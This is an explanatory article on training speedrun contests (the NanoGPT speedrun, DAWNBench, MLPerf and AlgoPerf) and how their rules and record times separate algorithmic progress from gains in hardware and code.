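# Training speedrun competitions as measurements of algorithmic progress

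## What a training speedrun fixes and what it measures

A training speedrun is a contest to bring a machine-learning model to a fixed level of quality in the shortest time. Organisers publish each record with its date and usually its code, so a long-running speedrun shows how quickly people have got better at training one particular model. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a community contest that Keller Jordan runs from a public code repository, entrants train a small language model on eight Nvidia H100s, graphics processors (GPUs) of a type that AI companies use for training. The baseline for measuring speedups is a 45-minute run that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published in May 2024. By March 2026 the record was 1.43 minutes. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counts 77 records by 36 contributors over that period and a total speedup of 31 times. The time has kept falling since.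 In *N-gram hinted language modeling*, Brunborg (2026) gives 39.9 seconds as the record he set out to beat in October 2026 and claims 6.7 seconds for his own entry.

Every entry up to March 2026 ran on the same number of the same chips, so the factor of 31 came from software. Software can shorten a training run by reducing the arithmetic it needs or by getting through the same arithmetic faster, and a record time includes both effects. Gundlach (2026) points out in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* that much of the research on progress in AI methods counts only the arithmetic. The factor of 31 therefore can't be compared directly with those estimates.

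### Training, tokens and loss

A language model uses a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to compute a probability for every possible next token in a stretch of text. Software splits text into tokens, which are common words, pieces of rarer words, and punctuation marks. The speedrun's starting model has 124 million parameters, the same number as the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

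Training proceeds in steps, each using a new batch of text. In each step, the model predicts the next token at every position in the batch, the program measures the error in those predictions, and a procedure called the optimizer slightly adjusts each parameter in a direction that should reduce the error. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) reports that one early version of the record code ran 5,100 steps over 2.67 billion tokens, or roughly half a million tokens a step.

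The error has an exact definition. For each position the program takes the probability $p_i$ that the model gave to the token that really came next, and averages the negative logarithms over all $n$ positions:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i$$

The speedrun scores a model by its cross-entropy loss per token, which is the average negative natural log of the probability the model gives the correct token. Lower is better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would score zero. The target is 3.28, which corresponds to a typical (geometric mean) probability of about 3.8 percent for the correct token, equivalent to guessing uniformly among about 27 options at every position. The target applies to validation loss, the loss on text that the model never saw in training, because a model can do well on its training text by memorising it. Jordan states the goal as a language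 model that assigns a probability of at least $e^{-3.28 \times 10{,}485{,}760}$ to the first 10,485,760 validation tokens of FineWeb, a public collection of web text. Any model that produces valid probabilities qualifies, regardless of how it computes them.

Time-to-target is the wall-clock time a training run takes to reach a fixed quality on held-out data. The NanoGPT rules fix the target, the stream of tokens and the hardware, and leave nearly everything else to the entrants, including the model's architecture, the optimizer and the batch size. The tokens must stay fixed because loss per token depends on how the tokenizer splits the text. In January 2025 one entrant beat the current record with a tokenizer that nearly halved the vocabulary, and Jordan listed the run as interesting but outside the rules.

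### Operations, chips and utilisation

Engineers count the arithmetic of a training run in FLOP, single floating-point operations such as one multiplication or one addition. Every chip has a peak speed, which for an H100 Gundlach puts at about 1,979 trillion operations per second. That is the chip's rating for 8-bit numbers, and its rating for 16-bit numbers is about half that. No real run stays at peak speed throughout, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a run achieves, and it can be low even when experts tune the run. Coleman, Kang and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark*, examined professionally tuned entries to two early contests. Some entries spent more than half of their time on communication between chips, and some top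 entries underused the chips' fastest arithmetic units by up to a factor of ten.

These quantities fit together in an identity:

$$T = \frac{C}{N \times P \times U}$$

Here $T$ is the training time in seconds, $C$ the total number of operations, $N$ the number of chips, $P$ the peak speed of one chip and $U$ the utilisation. If two entries use the same type and number of chips, $N$ and $P$ cancel when one time is divided by the other:

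$$\frac{T_0}{T_1} = \frac{C_0}{C_1} \times \frac{U_1}{U_0}$$

Algorithmic progress is a fall in the operations needed to reach the same quality. Systems improvement is running the same operations faster on the same hardware, which raises utilisation. The speedup is the saving in operations multiplied by the gain in utilisation. A comparison on the same hardware measures the two together, as software improvement.

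Because $P$ depends on the number format, we fix it at the peak for one reference format, say 16-bit. Switching to faster 8-bit numbers then raises $U$, so it counts as a systems improvement. The operation count $C$ is the number of training tokens times the operations per token. An optimizer that makes more progress per batch reduces the tokens needed, and a smaller model reduces the operations per token.

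Suppose two hypothetical entries each use eight chips with a peak of $10^{15}$ operations per second per chip. The older entry needs $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ operations and runs at 30 percent utilisation, or $2.4 \times 10^{15}$ operations per second, so it finishes in 1,000 seconds. The newer entry needs only $0.8 \times 10^{18}$ operations and runs at 40 percent utilisation, so it finishes in 250 seconds. The speedup of 4 is an operation saving of 3 times a utilisation gain of 1.33. A rival that cut the older entry's operations by a factor of 4 and left utilisation at 30 percent would also finish in 250 seconds, and nobody could distinguish it from the newer entry by time alone. Some algorithmic gains also do not appear in the record. An entry that needs half the older entry's operations, but suits the chip so poorly that utilisation drops to 15 percent, still takes 1,000 seconds.

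If a run starts at 30 percent utilisation, engineers who keep the same number format can gain at most a factor of 3.3 from better utilisation. Savings in operations have no known comparable limit. For utilisation alone to explain the factor of 31, Karpathy's run would have had to achieve about 3 percent of peak, or about 6 percent if later entrants had moved all the arithmetic to a format twice as fast. That is implausible because, as Gundlach notes, the code was highly optimised from the start. Much of the gain must therefore come from using fewer operations, though finding the exact share requires counting them.

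The identity also leaves out work done on ordinary processors (CPUs), which $N$ does not include. A server with eight H100s contains CPUs as well, and by Brunborg's account earlier entries left them mostly idle. His entry uses them to go through 37 billion tokens of text and build a table of which tokens tend to follow which sequences. The model on the GPUs receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. Counting only GPU operations shows an enormous reduction in computation, but part of the work has moved to the CPUs. Entries that run on the same hardware can therefore differ in how much of the machine they use.

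### From a speedup to a rate

A speedup of 4 over one year is a different finding from a speedup of 4 over five, so comparisons between contests need a rate. If the time falls from $T_0$ to $T_1$ over a period of $y$ years, the annual factor $g$ and the halving time $h$ are

$$g = \left(\frac{T_0}{T_1}\right)^{1/y} \qquad\qquad h = \frac{y \ln 2}{\ln (T_0/T_1)}$$

The annual factor is the constant yearly speedup that would lead from the first record time to the last, and the halving time is how long the record takes to halve at that pace. If the invented entries above were two years apart, the annual factor would be 2 and the halving time one year. If they were only eighteen months apart, the factor would be 2.52 and the halving time nine months.

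Annual factors multiply, as speedups do. In the two-year case, the operation saving of 3 is a factor of 1.73 a year and the utilisation gain of 1.33 is a factor of 1.15 a year, for a combined speedup of 2 a year. The algorithmic share of the progress is the logarithm of the operation saving divided by the logarithm of the total speedup, $\ln 3 / \ln 4$, or 79 percent.

Both formulas use only the two end points, so the result depends heavily on where the count starts and how carefully one measures the interval. Gundlach mentions that for 2019 to 2026 he subtracts the years and takes the seventh root, though one could also count both end years and take the eighth. For a hypothetical hundredfold gain, using the eighth root lowers the annual factor from 1.93 to 1.78. In a contest only a year or two old, moving the starting date by a few months changes the annual factor by more than that.

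### Why the target has to be a quality

Timing the run to a fixed quality requires a full training run for every idea tested. Throughput, the number of images or tokens processed per second, takes a few minutes to measure, and earlier benchmarks relied on it. But training time is the number of steps times the seconds per step, and many changes reduce one while increasing the other. A change that makes each step 10 percent shorter but requires 15 percent more steps raises throughput and lengthens the run by 3.5 percent.

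Larger batches keep more chips busy, but the model learns less from each example. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (Mattson, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) describes an image-recognition network that needed about 64 passes through its dataset with batches of 4,000 images. With batches of 16,000, it could need more than 80 passes and 30 percent more computation. A machine that gained 20 percent in throughput from the larger batches would therefore take about 8 percent longer to finish training.

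Lower-precision number formats carry a similar risk. Coleman and colleagues wrote in 2018 that a naive switch to 16-bit numbers stopped models from learning properly until researchers found a correction, and that 8-bit numbers generally still caused this problem. According to Brunborg's list of records, NanoGPT entrants were using 8-bit arithmetic in large parts of the model by 2026. A short trial cannot settle whether such a change is safe. Mattson and colleagues point out that the error curves of two formats may separate only after tens of passes through the data.

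Throughput also misses improvements in learning that slow each step down. With Muon, an optimizer that entered the NanoGPT contest in 2024, a model learns about 1.5 times as much from each sample, by Jordan's figures, and each step takes less than 2 percent longer. Muon therefore slightly lowers throughput but gives a speedup of nearly 1.5 in time-to-target. *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026), a Yale student's write-up of a record set with two classmates, Andrew Xu and Ben Xu, describes the same trade-off on a much smaller scale. They added a small learnable component to the model's attention layers, which improved learning enough to let them drop 30 steps, for a net saving of 0.6 seconds.

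A speedrun could instead count the steps needed to reach the target, rather than the time. The NanoGPT community has a separate track for optimizers that does this, with the model and data fixed. The company Prime Intellect has set AI agents to work on it. Counting steps removes hardware utilisation from the comparison, but an optimizer that halves the number of steps and triples the time each one takes would win even though training takes longer.

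### Three ways to design the contest

A quality target alone does not make two entries comparable. DAWNBench, which a Stanford group launched in 2017, measured time-to-accuracy, the time to reach a fixed accuracy on a fixed dataset. It left the hardware, model and training method open. MLPerf, an industry consortium's benchmark, followed in 2018. Coleman and colleagues found that early entries to the two benchmarks used between 2 and 640 processors and achieved speedups of 1.6 to more than 1,400 times over the reference code. Much of the difference in speed came from using more chips. Mattson and colleagues considered DAWNBench's openness an obstacle to fair comparisons between systems, so MLPerf's closed division prescribes the model and optimizer but lets entrants adjust some settings to the size of the machine.

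The competition does not prescribe the hardware. In the June 2026 round, the fastest results that NVIDIA lists used between 64 and 8,192 GPUs, depending on the task. The cloud company CoreWeave trained the same model, DeepSeek-V3, in 5.54 minutes on 2,048 GPUs, 3.09 minutes on 4,096 and 2.02 minutes on 8,192. CoreWeave calls this scaling near-linear, but four times as many GPUs made training only 2.7 times as fast, and the fastest run used 46 percent more GPU time than the slowest. Either utilisation fell or the larger machine needed more operations. These figures are useful to hardware buyers, but the drop from 5.54 to 2.02 minutes does not measure progress in training methods.

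| Contest | The rules fix | Entrants choose | What a difference between two times means |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAWNBench | Dataset and accuracy target | Hardware, model, training method | Hardware and software improvement in unknown proportions, unless both entries used the same chips |
| MLPerf, closed division | Dataset, target, model and optimizer | Hardware and the code that runs the model on it | More or faster chips, plus systems improvement; almost no room for algorithmic progress |
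| NanoGPT speedrun | Data, loss target and eight H100s | Model, optimizer and code | Software improvement: the operation saving times the utilisation gain |

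## Rules and results of DAWNBench, MLPerf and AlgoPerf

### DAWNBench and the effect of more machines

DAWNBench ran as a competition from November 2017 to April 2018, and its organisers, Coleman and colleagues, kept accepting faster entries afterwards. Entrants could train a model to classify the photographs in ImageNet, classify the much smaller pictures in CIFAR-10, or answer questions about passages of text. The organisers ranked training entries by time-to-target and, if the entrant had rented hardware from a public cloud, also by the dollar cost of reaching the target. Separate rankings covered the speed and cost of running a finished model.

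For ImageNet, the target was 93 percent top-5 accuracy, meaning the correct label had to be among the model's five most likely guesses for 93 percent of the validation images. Entrants could use any method to reach it. The research group fast.ai used progressive resizing, which starts training on shrunken images and moves to larger ones later, reducing computation early in the run. One entry for Google's TPU chips replaced the usual ResNet-50 network with a different design, AmoebaNet-D. Both changed the computation itself, so DAWNBench times reflected some algorithmic progress.

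In April 2018 Google, Intel, fast.ai and others reached the target in under 30 minutes. Later entrants cut the time to under 3 minutes. This tenfold fall doesn't show how fast software improved, because a team with enough money could cut its time just by adding chips.

Entries to the first MLPerf round give an idea of how much extra machines can speed up training. Coleman and colleagues compared pairs of official entries that trained the same model, one on a single server and the other on many. Each server was an NVIDIA DGX-1 with eight V100 GPUs. The last column below is the number of servers divided by the speedup in time-to-target, which gives the large run's total hardware time as a multiple of the small run's.

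| Model and task | Servers | Passes through the data | Speedup in throughput | Speedup in time-to-target | Relative hardware time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, translation | 1 → 24 | 2 → 6 | 10.9× | 3.6× | 6.7× |
| GNMT, translation | 1 → 32 | 3 → 5 | 10.9× | 6.5× | 4.9× |
| ResNet, image classification | 1 → 80 | 63 → 82 | 28.2× | 21.6× | 3.7× |
| SSD, object detection | 1 → 8 | 49 → 55 | 4.6× | 4.1× | 2.0× |
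| Mask R-CNN, object detection | 1 → 8 | 13 → 14 | 4.2× | 3.9× | 2.1× |

Eighty servers trained the image-classification model 21.6 times as fast as one server. This speedup was more than double the speedup in the DAWNBench record, and it required no newer chips and little change in method beyond a larger batch. DAWNBench entrants also improved their methods, but two record times aren't enough to work out how much those improvements contributed. The 80-server run used 3.7 times as much hardware time to reach the same accuracy, so if the rules don't limit hardware, a record time can fall while training becomes less efficient.

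The Transformer row has the widest gap between throughput and time. With 24 times as many servers, throughput rose only 10.9 times, so each server did about 45 percent as much work per second as a single server working alone. The batch size had grown from about 10,000 to 492,000, and with batches that large the model needed three times as many passes through the data. Dividing 10.9 by 3 gives the speedup of 3.6 in time-to-target. Measuring only throughput would have overstated the Transformer's gain threefold. In every row, the speedup in time-to-target is the speedup in throughput divided by the factor by which the number of passes rose.

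DAWNBench's cost metric corrects for some of this. A team that rents ten times as many machines for a tenth of the time pays the same amount, so it can't lower its cost just by adding machines. If the extra machines make training less efficient, as in every row of the table, the cost rises. But the cost also falls when a cloud company cuts its prices or installs better chips, so the metric combines the effects of software, hardware and prices.

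Coleman and colleagues left CIFAR-10 out of their analysis because the task is much smaller than companies' production workloads, but its small size suits a contest on a single chip. Keller Jordan later trained a model to DAWNBench's CIFAR-10 target of 94 percent in 3.29 seconds, and then in about 2.6 seconds with the Muon optimizer. Both runs used one Nvidia A100, so the speedup of nearly 1.3 times did not come from extra hardware.

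### What MLPerf entrants may change

The first round of MLPerf Training, v0.5, ended in December 2018 and had seven tasks: image classification, two kinds of object detection, two kinds of translation, recommending films, and playing Go on a small board. For each task, the organisers publish a reference implementation, a program that defines the model and training procedure exactly but is not tuned for speed.

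Entrants in the closed division can rewrite this program for their own hardware as long as the model, its initial parameters, the optimizer, the data processing and the data order stay mathematically equivalent. Entrants in the open division need to keep only the dataset and the quality measure. They can change the model, the optimizer and the treatment of the data, much as DAWNBench entrants could.

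Requiring entrants to copy the reference exactly would favour machines of the size it was written for. A machine with hundreds of chips needs larger batches than one with 16, and larger batches need a different learning rate, the setting that controls how far each step moves the parameters. Closed-division entrants may therefore adjust the batch size and the learning-rate schedule, along with a few settings specific to each model. For the Transformer and the film recommender, the original rules also let entrants choose between the optimizer Adam and a variant called Lazy Adam. Mattson and colleagues kept the list of adjustable settings short because unrestricted tuning would have favoured the companies that could afford the most trial runs.

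The organisers also let entrants copy each other's hyperparameters, which are settings such as the batch size and learning rate that people choose before training. After the submission deadline, an entrant can adopt a rival's hyperparameters for a task and submit again, provided that nothing else about the hardware or software changes. Mattson and colleagues report that this borrowing improved several results in the first two rounds. It usually happened between systems of similar size, but the settings sometimes worked across different number formats and even across CPUs, GPUs and TPUs.

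Borrowing settings makes a comparison between two vendors fairer, since neither loses merely because the other found a better learning rate. It also lets a good setting spread to many entrants within one round. Some of the improvement between rounds may then come from runs that need fewer passes through the data, which is algorithmic progress even though the model and optimizer are unchanged.

MLPerf's clock starts when the system first touches training or validation data and stops when the model reaches the target. The measured time excludes starting the machine, up to 20 minutes of creating and compiling the model, and the one-time conversion of the dataset into a convenient file format. Entrants may not use that conversion to do work that belongs in the timed run, such as cutting and storing different crops of each image in advance when the training procedure calls for making crops during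 the run.

Mattson and colleagues defend the compilation allowance by arguing that the public datasets are small. A large machine can process them in minutes, so compilation could take up much of the total time, whereas it would hardly matter in a long industrial run. But the allowance also lets an entrant spend several untimed minutes preparing code that shortens the measured run by a few seconds. The shortest time NVIDIA listed in June 2026 was 0.4 minutes. If the 20-minute allowance still applies, it is 50 times as long as that run.

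### Six months on the same chips

MLPerf's second round, v0.6, came six months after the first, with no new generation of chips in between. Mattson and colleagues compared the fastest 16-chip entries in each round and found an average speedup of 1.3 times. This is close to a same-hardware comparison, although the fastest entry could have used a different type of chip in each round.

The organisers had also raised some of the targets. The image classification target went from 74.9 to 75.9 percent accuracy on the first guess, the lighter object-detection target from a score of 21.2 to 23, and one of the translation targets from 21.8 to 24. The other object-detection and translation targets stayed the same. Models normally take longer to reach a higher target, so the gains on those three tasks would probably have been larger than the published ones if the targets had stayed constant. This is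 less clear for the translation task, because the organisers had also changed its model to improve quality.

Some of the improvement came from a rule change in v0.6, when the organisers allowed an optimizer called LARS for image classification with large batches. LARS scales the learning rate separately for each layer, which helps keep training stable when batches are large. Researchers had published it in 2017, so a jump in the 2019 results partly reflects when the organisers allowed it. The change should have helped the largest machines most, because they use the largest batches, and had less effect on the 16-chip systems behind the figure of 1.3.

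Over the same six months, the fastest overall entries came to use far more chips. Mattson and colleagues give an average increase of 5.5 times in their text, but the caption of their chart gives 5.5 as the maximum. If one task became 1.3 times faster at a fixed number of chips, and its fastest entrant also used 5.5 times as many chips with no loss of efficiency, its record time would fall by a factor of about 7. Software would account for only 13 percent of that fall on a logarithmic scale, but the record table alone would not show how much came from software and how much from added chips.

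Most of the remaining improvement is systems improvement because the closed-division rules keep the model and optimizer the same. The number of operations can fall only through better settings or a change in the rules. With a fixed number of chips, engineers also have little need to change the batch size, so they are left with improving the code that runs the operations.

That code could have been much faster. In fast.ai's DAWNBench entry, Coleman and colleagues found that about 85 percent of the GPU's time went on routines that did not use its fast matrix units. Some of the most time-consuming were mathematically trivial. ReLU, for example, only replaces negative numbers with zero, but the chip has to fetch every number from memory and write it back. If the preceding layer also accesses memory, a programmer can fuse the two routines so that the intermediate result stays on the chip and the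 same arithmetic takes less time.

### MLPerf in 2026 and the vendors' claims

MLCommons (2026), the organisation that now runs MLPerf, published the results of Training v6.0 on 16 June 2026. The round added two tasks, training the mixture-of-experts language models DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS 20B. In such a model, each token passes through only a few of many specialised sub-networks. The table gives the times NVIDIA lists as its records and the GPU-hours calculated from them.

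| Task | GPU type | GPUs | Minutes | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | GB200 | 8,192 | 7.07 | 965 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion parameters | GB300 | 8,192 | 2.02 | 276 |
| FLUX.1, image generation | GB300 | 512 | 17.1 | 146 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | GB200 | 1,024 | 4.46 | 76 |
| GPT-OSS, 20 billion parameters | GB300 | 512 | 7.43 | 63 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters, fine-tuning | GB300 | 512 | 0.40 | 3.4 |
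| DLRM-dcnv2, recommendation | GB300 | 64 | 0.67 | 0.7 |

These times are for reaching the benchmark's target, which takes a tiny fraction of the computation companies use to train such models in full. They are also a poor guide to how much computation each task takes. The DeepSeek-V3 run took less than an eighth as long as the FLUX.1 run but used nearly twice as many GPU-hours.

None of the seven models from 2018 is on this list. MLPerf's organisers replace tasks to keep up with what companies train. This makes sense if the aim is to help people buy hardware, but it means that no single MLPerf record history runs from 2018 to 2026. A shorter series on one type of chip is possible, since chips often stay in the contest for several rounds. Narasimhan reports in *NVIDIA, Partners Show Leading AI Performance and Versatility in MLPerf* that the A100 still had the most wins in the Training 2.0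 round, two years after its debut. One could measure software improvement by following A100 entries for one task at one chip count, starting a new series whenever the organisers changed the model or the target.

The vendors' accounts of the 2026 round fit the idea that closed-division gains are mostly systems improvement. NVIDIA moved the large matrix multiplications in DeepSeek-V3's attention layers from 16-bit to 8-bit inputs, which its chips process faster. It also fused several of the small routines that decide which sub-networks handle a token. AMD (2026) used a recipe with 4-bit numbers for its language-model entries.

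According to NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* page, its GB300 systems trained up to 1.6 times as fast as its GB200 systems with the same number of chips. Because the chips differ, this comparison does not isolate the effect of software. Both chips belong to the Blackwell family, and one of the six entries NVIDIA cites for its comparison of Blackwell systems comes from the earlier v5.1 round, so the comparison may also reflect some software improvement.

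NVIDIA names two different chips for its DeepSeek-V3 run on 8,192 GPUs: GB300 in its technical blog, as in the table above, and GB200 on the page with the factor of 1.6. This makes it unclear whether a comparison with another round involves the same hardware. Readers can check the interactive table on MLCommons' *MLPerf Training* page, where they can filter the entries and open the details of each system. MLCommons also publishes the vendors' descriptions of their entries, but its *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026) carries a notice that these statements do not reflect MLCommons' own views.

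### AlgoPerf: only the training algorithm may change

MLPerf's closed division keeps the training algorithm nearly fixed while hardware and code vary. AlgoPerf, from another MLCommons working group, fixes the hardware and lets the training algorithm vary. Researchers had no convincing way to compare training algorithms, and Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023) believed this had stalled progress, so they introduced AlgoPerf in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*.

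The first AlgoPerf competition drew 18 submissions from 10 teams, according to *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025). Its eight tasks, called workloads, covered predicting clicks on advertisements, reconstructing MRI scans, predicting properties of molecules, translating text, classifying images and recognising speech, with two models each for the last two. Every workload had a fixed model, dataset, loss function, quality target and time limit. Time limits ranged from a little over two hours for click prediction to about 21.5 hours for one of the image classification models. All runs used machines with eight V100 GPUs, and according to MLCommons' *AlgoPerf* results page, the organisers did all the scoring runs.

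An AlgoPerf submission consists of four functions, which update the model's parameters, set up the optimizer's internal state, select the training examples and choose the batch size. Entrants can't change the model or the code that runs it. They can tailor only the batch size to each workload, so the same algorithm has to work on click, scan and speech data.

Tuning is the usual weak point of such comparisons, because a published optimizer often leaves the learning rate and other hyperparameters to the user, and whoever tunes more carefully gets the better result. AlgoPerf therefore has two sets of rules. Under external tuning, the organisers train each workload with five hyperparameter settings, drawn from a range or list that the entrant supplies for all workloads, and count the fastest run. Under self-tuning, there is one run with three times the time limit, and any search for good settings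 counts towards the measured time. In both cases, the organisers repeat the procedure five times and take the median.

The organisers also trained each algorithm on six altered versions of the workloads, drawn at random after the entrants had frozen their code. One had a different activation function. An algorithm that failed on an altered version lost its score on the original. Kasimbeg and colleagues found that these held-out workloads barely changed the ranking and recommend dropping them to save money, though they concede that the prospect of being tested on them may have kept entrants from specialising too narrowly.

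### How AlgoPerf turns eight times into one score

Mattson and colleagues had refused to give MLPerf a single overall score, because no weighting of the tasks would suit every user and because many vendors enter only some of them. AlgoPerf needs one, since it is looking for an algorithm that works in general. Let $t_{s,w}$ be the time that submission $s$ takes on workload $w$, and let $r_{s,w}$ be that time divided by the best valid time of any submission on the same workload. The performance profile $\rho_s(\tau)$ is the fraction of the eight workloads on which $r_{s,w}$ is at most $\tau$. The score is the normalised area under this profile:

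$$B_s = \frac{1}{\tau_{\max}-1}\int_{1}^{\tau_{\max}} \rho_s(\tau)\, d\tau$$

In the first competition $\tau_{\max}$ was 4, so the integral reduces to the average of $(4 - r_{s,w})/3$ over the workloads. This term is 1 for the fastest submission on a workload and falls to 0 for one that takes four times as long. A submission that misses the target also gets 0 for that workload.

An implementation of Distributed Shampoo by a team at Meta won under external tuning. It was the fastest on click prediction and scored 1 point there. On translation it used 80 percent of the time limit while the fastest submission used 33 percent, a ratio of 2.42, which scored 0.53 points. On ResNet-50, one of the image-classification models, it did not reach the target reliably and scored 0. Its average over all eight workloads was 0.78. The table gives this result and some others from Kasimbeg and colleagues, with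 the time savings converted into speedup factors.

| Submission, external tuning | Score | Workloads that counted | Average saving in time | As a speedup factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed Shampoo | 0.78 | 7 | 27.9% | 1.39 |
| Schedule-Free AdamW | 0.71 | 6 | 26.6% | 1.36 |
| Generalized Adam | 0.64 | 6 | 10.9% | 1.12 |
| Baseline (NAdamW) | 0.57 | 6 | 0% | 1.00 |
| CASPR Adaptive | 0.47 | 4 | 24.3% | 1.32 |

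Kasimbeg and colleagues describe the winner as 28 percent faster. Their published run times show that this means 28 percent less time, which is a speedup of 1.39 in the sense used for records such as the NanoGPT speedrun's. When calculating the average, they treated a submission that missed a target as if it had reached it exactly at the time limit. The winner and the baseline both missed the target on ResNet-50, so that workload adds a saving of zero to the average. On the other seven workloads, the average saving is about 32 percent.

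CASPR Adaptive shows why the organisers did not rank by average speed. It was very fast on some workloads and ranked third by average time saved, but only half of its workloads counted, and it finished eighth on score. The winner was the fastest on only two workloads, and five submissions were the fastest on at least one. Of those five, only Generalized Adam reliably reached the ResNet-50 target, and it used 97 percent of the time limit. A user who cares about one kind of model could reasonably prefer an algorithm that did not win.

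Distributed Shampoo and Adam both scale parameter updates according to the recent history of the gradients, which indicate how to change the parameters to reduce the error. Adam and its relative NAdamW do this for each parameter separately, while Shampoo also takes into account how the parameters within a layer vary together. This requires extra arithmetic at every step, but on AlgoPerf, which measures training time, Shampoo saved enough steps to make up for it.

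The margins were much smaller under self-tuning. Schedule-Free AdamW won with a score of 0.85 against 0.82 for the baseline, and saved about 8 percent of the training time. No other submission beat the baseline. The next best took nearly twice as long on average, and the worst almost four times as long. On the seven workloads that both could train, the winner was also about 10 percent faster than the external-tuning baseline, although that baseline used five machines to try settings in parallel.

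### Keeping the code out of the comparison

AlgoPerf accepts submissions written in either of two programming frameworks, JAX and PyTorch. Early in the preparations, the same algorithm on the same workload could take over 60 percent longer in PyTorch than in JAX. A speech-recognition workload instead ran twice as fast in PyTorch, because that version used a specialised routine. These gaps are larger than the winning margin, so if the code had stayed unequal, the choice of framework could easily have decided the winner.

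The organisers rewrote and recompiled the workloads until the differences in speed between JAX and PyTorch were within about 12 percent, with each framework faster on some tasks. The baseline ran in JAX and the winner in PyTorch, so the remaining differences could still have affected the headline result. But the final PyTorch versions were about 2 percent slower on average across the eight workloads, so if anything the winner was at a slight disadvantage.

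Because AlgoPerf fixes the chips and the model code, the speedup of 1.39 is almost entirely algorithmic progress, minus any time the new algorithm adds to each step. It excludes progress from better architectures, which also reduce the operations needed to reach a given quality but are forbidden by the rules. The figure is also not an annual rate, because the organisers scored all submissions together against one baseline, and the algorithms behind them date from different years. Measuring a rate would require repeated rounds with the same workloads, which would take a lot of compute. The first competition took more than 4,000 training runs and about 49,000 hours on eight-GPU machines, or 5.6 years for a single machine.

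Kasimbeg and colleagues suggested cutting the repetitions from five to three and adding one or two workloads. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) reports newer results from three repetitions on nine workloads, including results for the optimizer Muon. Because the workloads changed, the new times are hard to link to the old ones.

Submissions still performed inconsistently across workloads in this round. There were two Muon submissions, one in JAX and one in PyTorch, with different fixed hyperparameters. The JAX version reached higher accuracy on both image-classification models, but levelled off below the target on molecules and translation. An optimizer's performance therefore depends on its settings and implementation as well as its algorithm. Cautious NAdamW, a variant of the old baseline, had a loss spike on click prediction and got worse after about four hours on one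 of the speech workloads.

Muon can do better than a standard optimizer for a given amount of data but worse for a given amount of training time. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compares it with AdamW on two small language models and two image tasks, with five paired runs each, using the area under the validation-loss curve to measure performance over the whole run. On the smaller language model, Muon was 3.3 percent better when loss was plotted against data and 7 percent worse when it was plotted against time. On the larger one, it was 4.5 percent better and 3.4 percent worse, though the two optimizers' final losses after equal training time were too close to separate. On the image tasks, Muon was 17 to 22 percent better whether loss was plotted against data or time.

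The result reverses on the language models because Muon's calculations take extra time. They add little to each step in the NanoGPT speedrun, but on a model with very short steps they can use up all the time that the better learning saves.

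## The rules and record history of the NanoGPT speedrun

Unlike AlgoPerf, the NanoGPT speedrun lets entrants alter the model and its code as well as the optimizer, so it needs few rules.

### What entrants may change

Jordan chose a target validation loss of 3.28 to match Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2. Under his rules as of October 2025, an entrant setting a new record had to leave the training and validation data unchanged, reach a mean validation loss of at most 3.28, and add no extra settings for the compiler, which turns the training code into routines for the GPU.

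The first condition applies only to the stream of tokens. Entrants can choose the batch size, the sequence length and how far back the model can attend, and they can make different choices for training and validation. Two records from September 2025 let some layers attend further back during validation than during training.

The second condition has to allow for chance, because two runs of the same code end at slightly different losses. Entrants therefore submit logs from enough runs to show, at a significance level of 0.01, that the mean loss meets the target. In February 2025 this requirement applied to every entry. Jordan later exempted entries that only make the code faster without changing the learning procedure, reasoning that such changes shouldn't affect the loss.

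The third condition dates from early 2025, when Jordan changed how he timed the runs. Until then, the clock had skipped the first ten training steps to let the GPU routines warm up. Now the program warms up on dummy data before the clock starts, and every real step counts, which added 0.85 seconds. Jordan also banned a compiler option that searched for faster routines for about 25 untimed minutes and saved about 3 seconds in the timed run. Together the two changes lengthened record 21 from 2.933 to 2.997 minutes. A newer version of PyTorch brought it to 3.014 minutes in May 2025. The listed times therefore rise here even though the training methods did not get worse, and a speedup measured across the change comes out about 3 percent too small.

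The measured time still excludes ordinary compilation, which takes about seven minutes on the first run, but it includes compilation in the middle of a run. This affected the Yale students when they trained on short sequences first and longer ones later. They calculated that this would save about 3 seconds, but each change of length triggered another compilation, and *modded nanoGPT WR* reports that the three compilations took more time than the shorter sequences saved.

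The contest originally limited model size. An early version of the project page, kept by the software index Ecosyste.ms, describes the task as training a model with 124 million active parameters, meaning those used to process one token. Jordan's later wording requires only a neural network. Even the original limit allowed the total number of parameters to grow, because it counted only active ones. In December 2024, record 14 added value embeddings, tables with a row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. The model looks up each token's row and mixes it into its attention layers. A table of GPT-2's width has about 39 million parameters, nearly a third as many as the whole starting model, but looking up a row takes almost no arithmetic.

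The early page also lists two times for Karpathy's run, 90 minutes on eight A100s and 45 minutes on eight H100s, so newer chips alone halved the time.

A second track has a target loss of 2.92, which Karpathy's run with a 350-million-parameter model reached in 5.8 hours. Jordan opened the track in January 2025 with a scaled-up version of the small-track code that took 29.3 minutes, and entrants had cut the time to 24.5 minutes by April.

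### The records

The table below follows Jordan's list up to October 2025. After that, *Aster* (2026) reports 95.2 seconds for an entry by the AI research system of that name, and the Yale students report 81.2 seconds for theirs. Yiping Wang reports 77.34 seconds for an entry from Recursive_SI in a post included in Backlist's *@ypwang61* (2026). The last two rows use Brunborg's figures.

| Record | Date | Time | Main change | Speedup over baseline |
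|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 May 2024 | 45 min | Karpathy's llm.c run | 1.0× |
| 2 | 6 June 2024 | 31.4 min | Tuned learning rate, new encoding of token positions | 1.4× |
| 3 | 4 October 2024 | 24.9 min | Muon optimizer | 1.8× |
| 5 | 14 October 2024 | 15.2 min | New activation function and other changes to the model | 3.0× |
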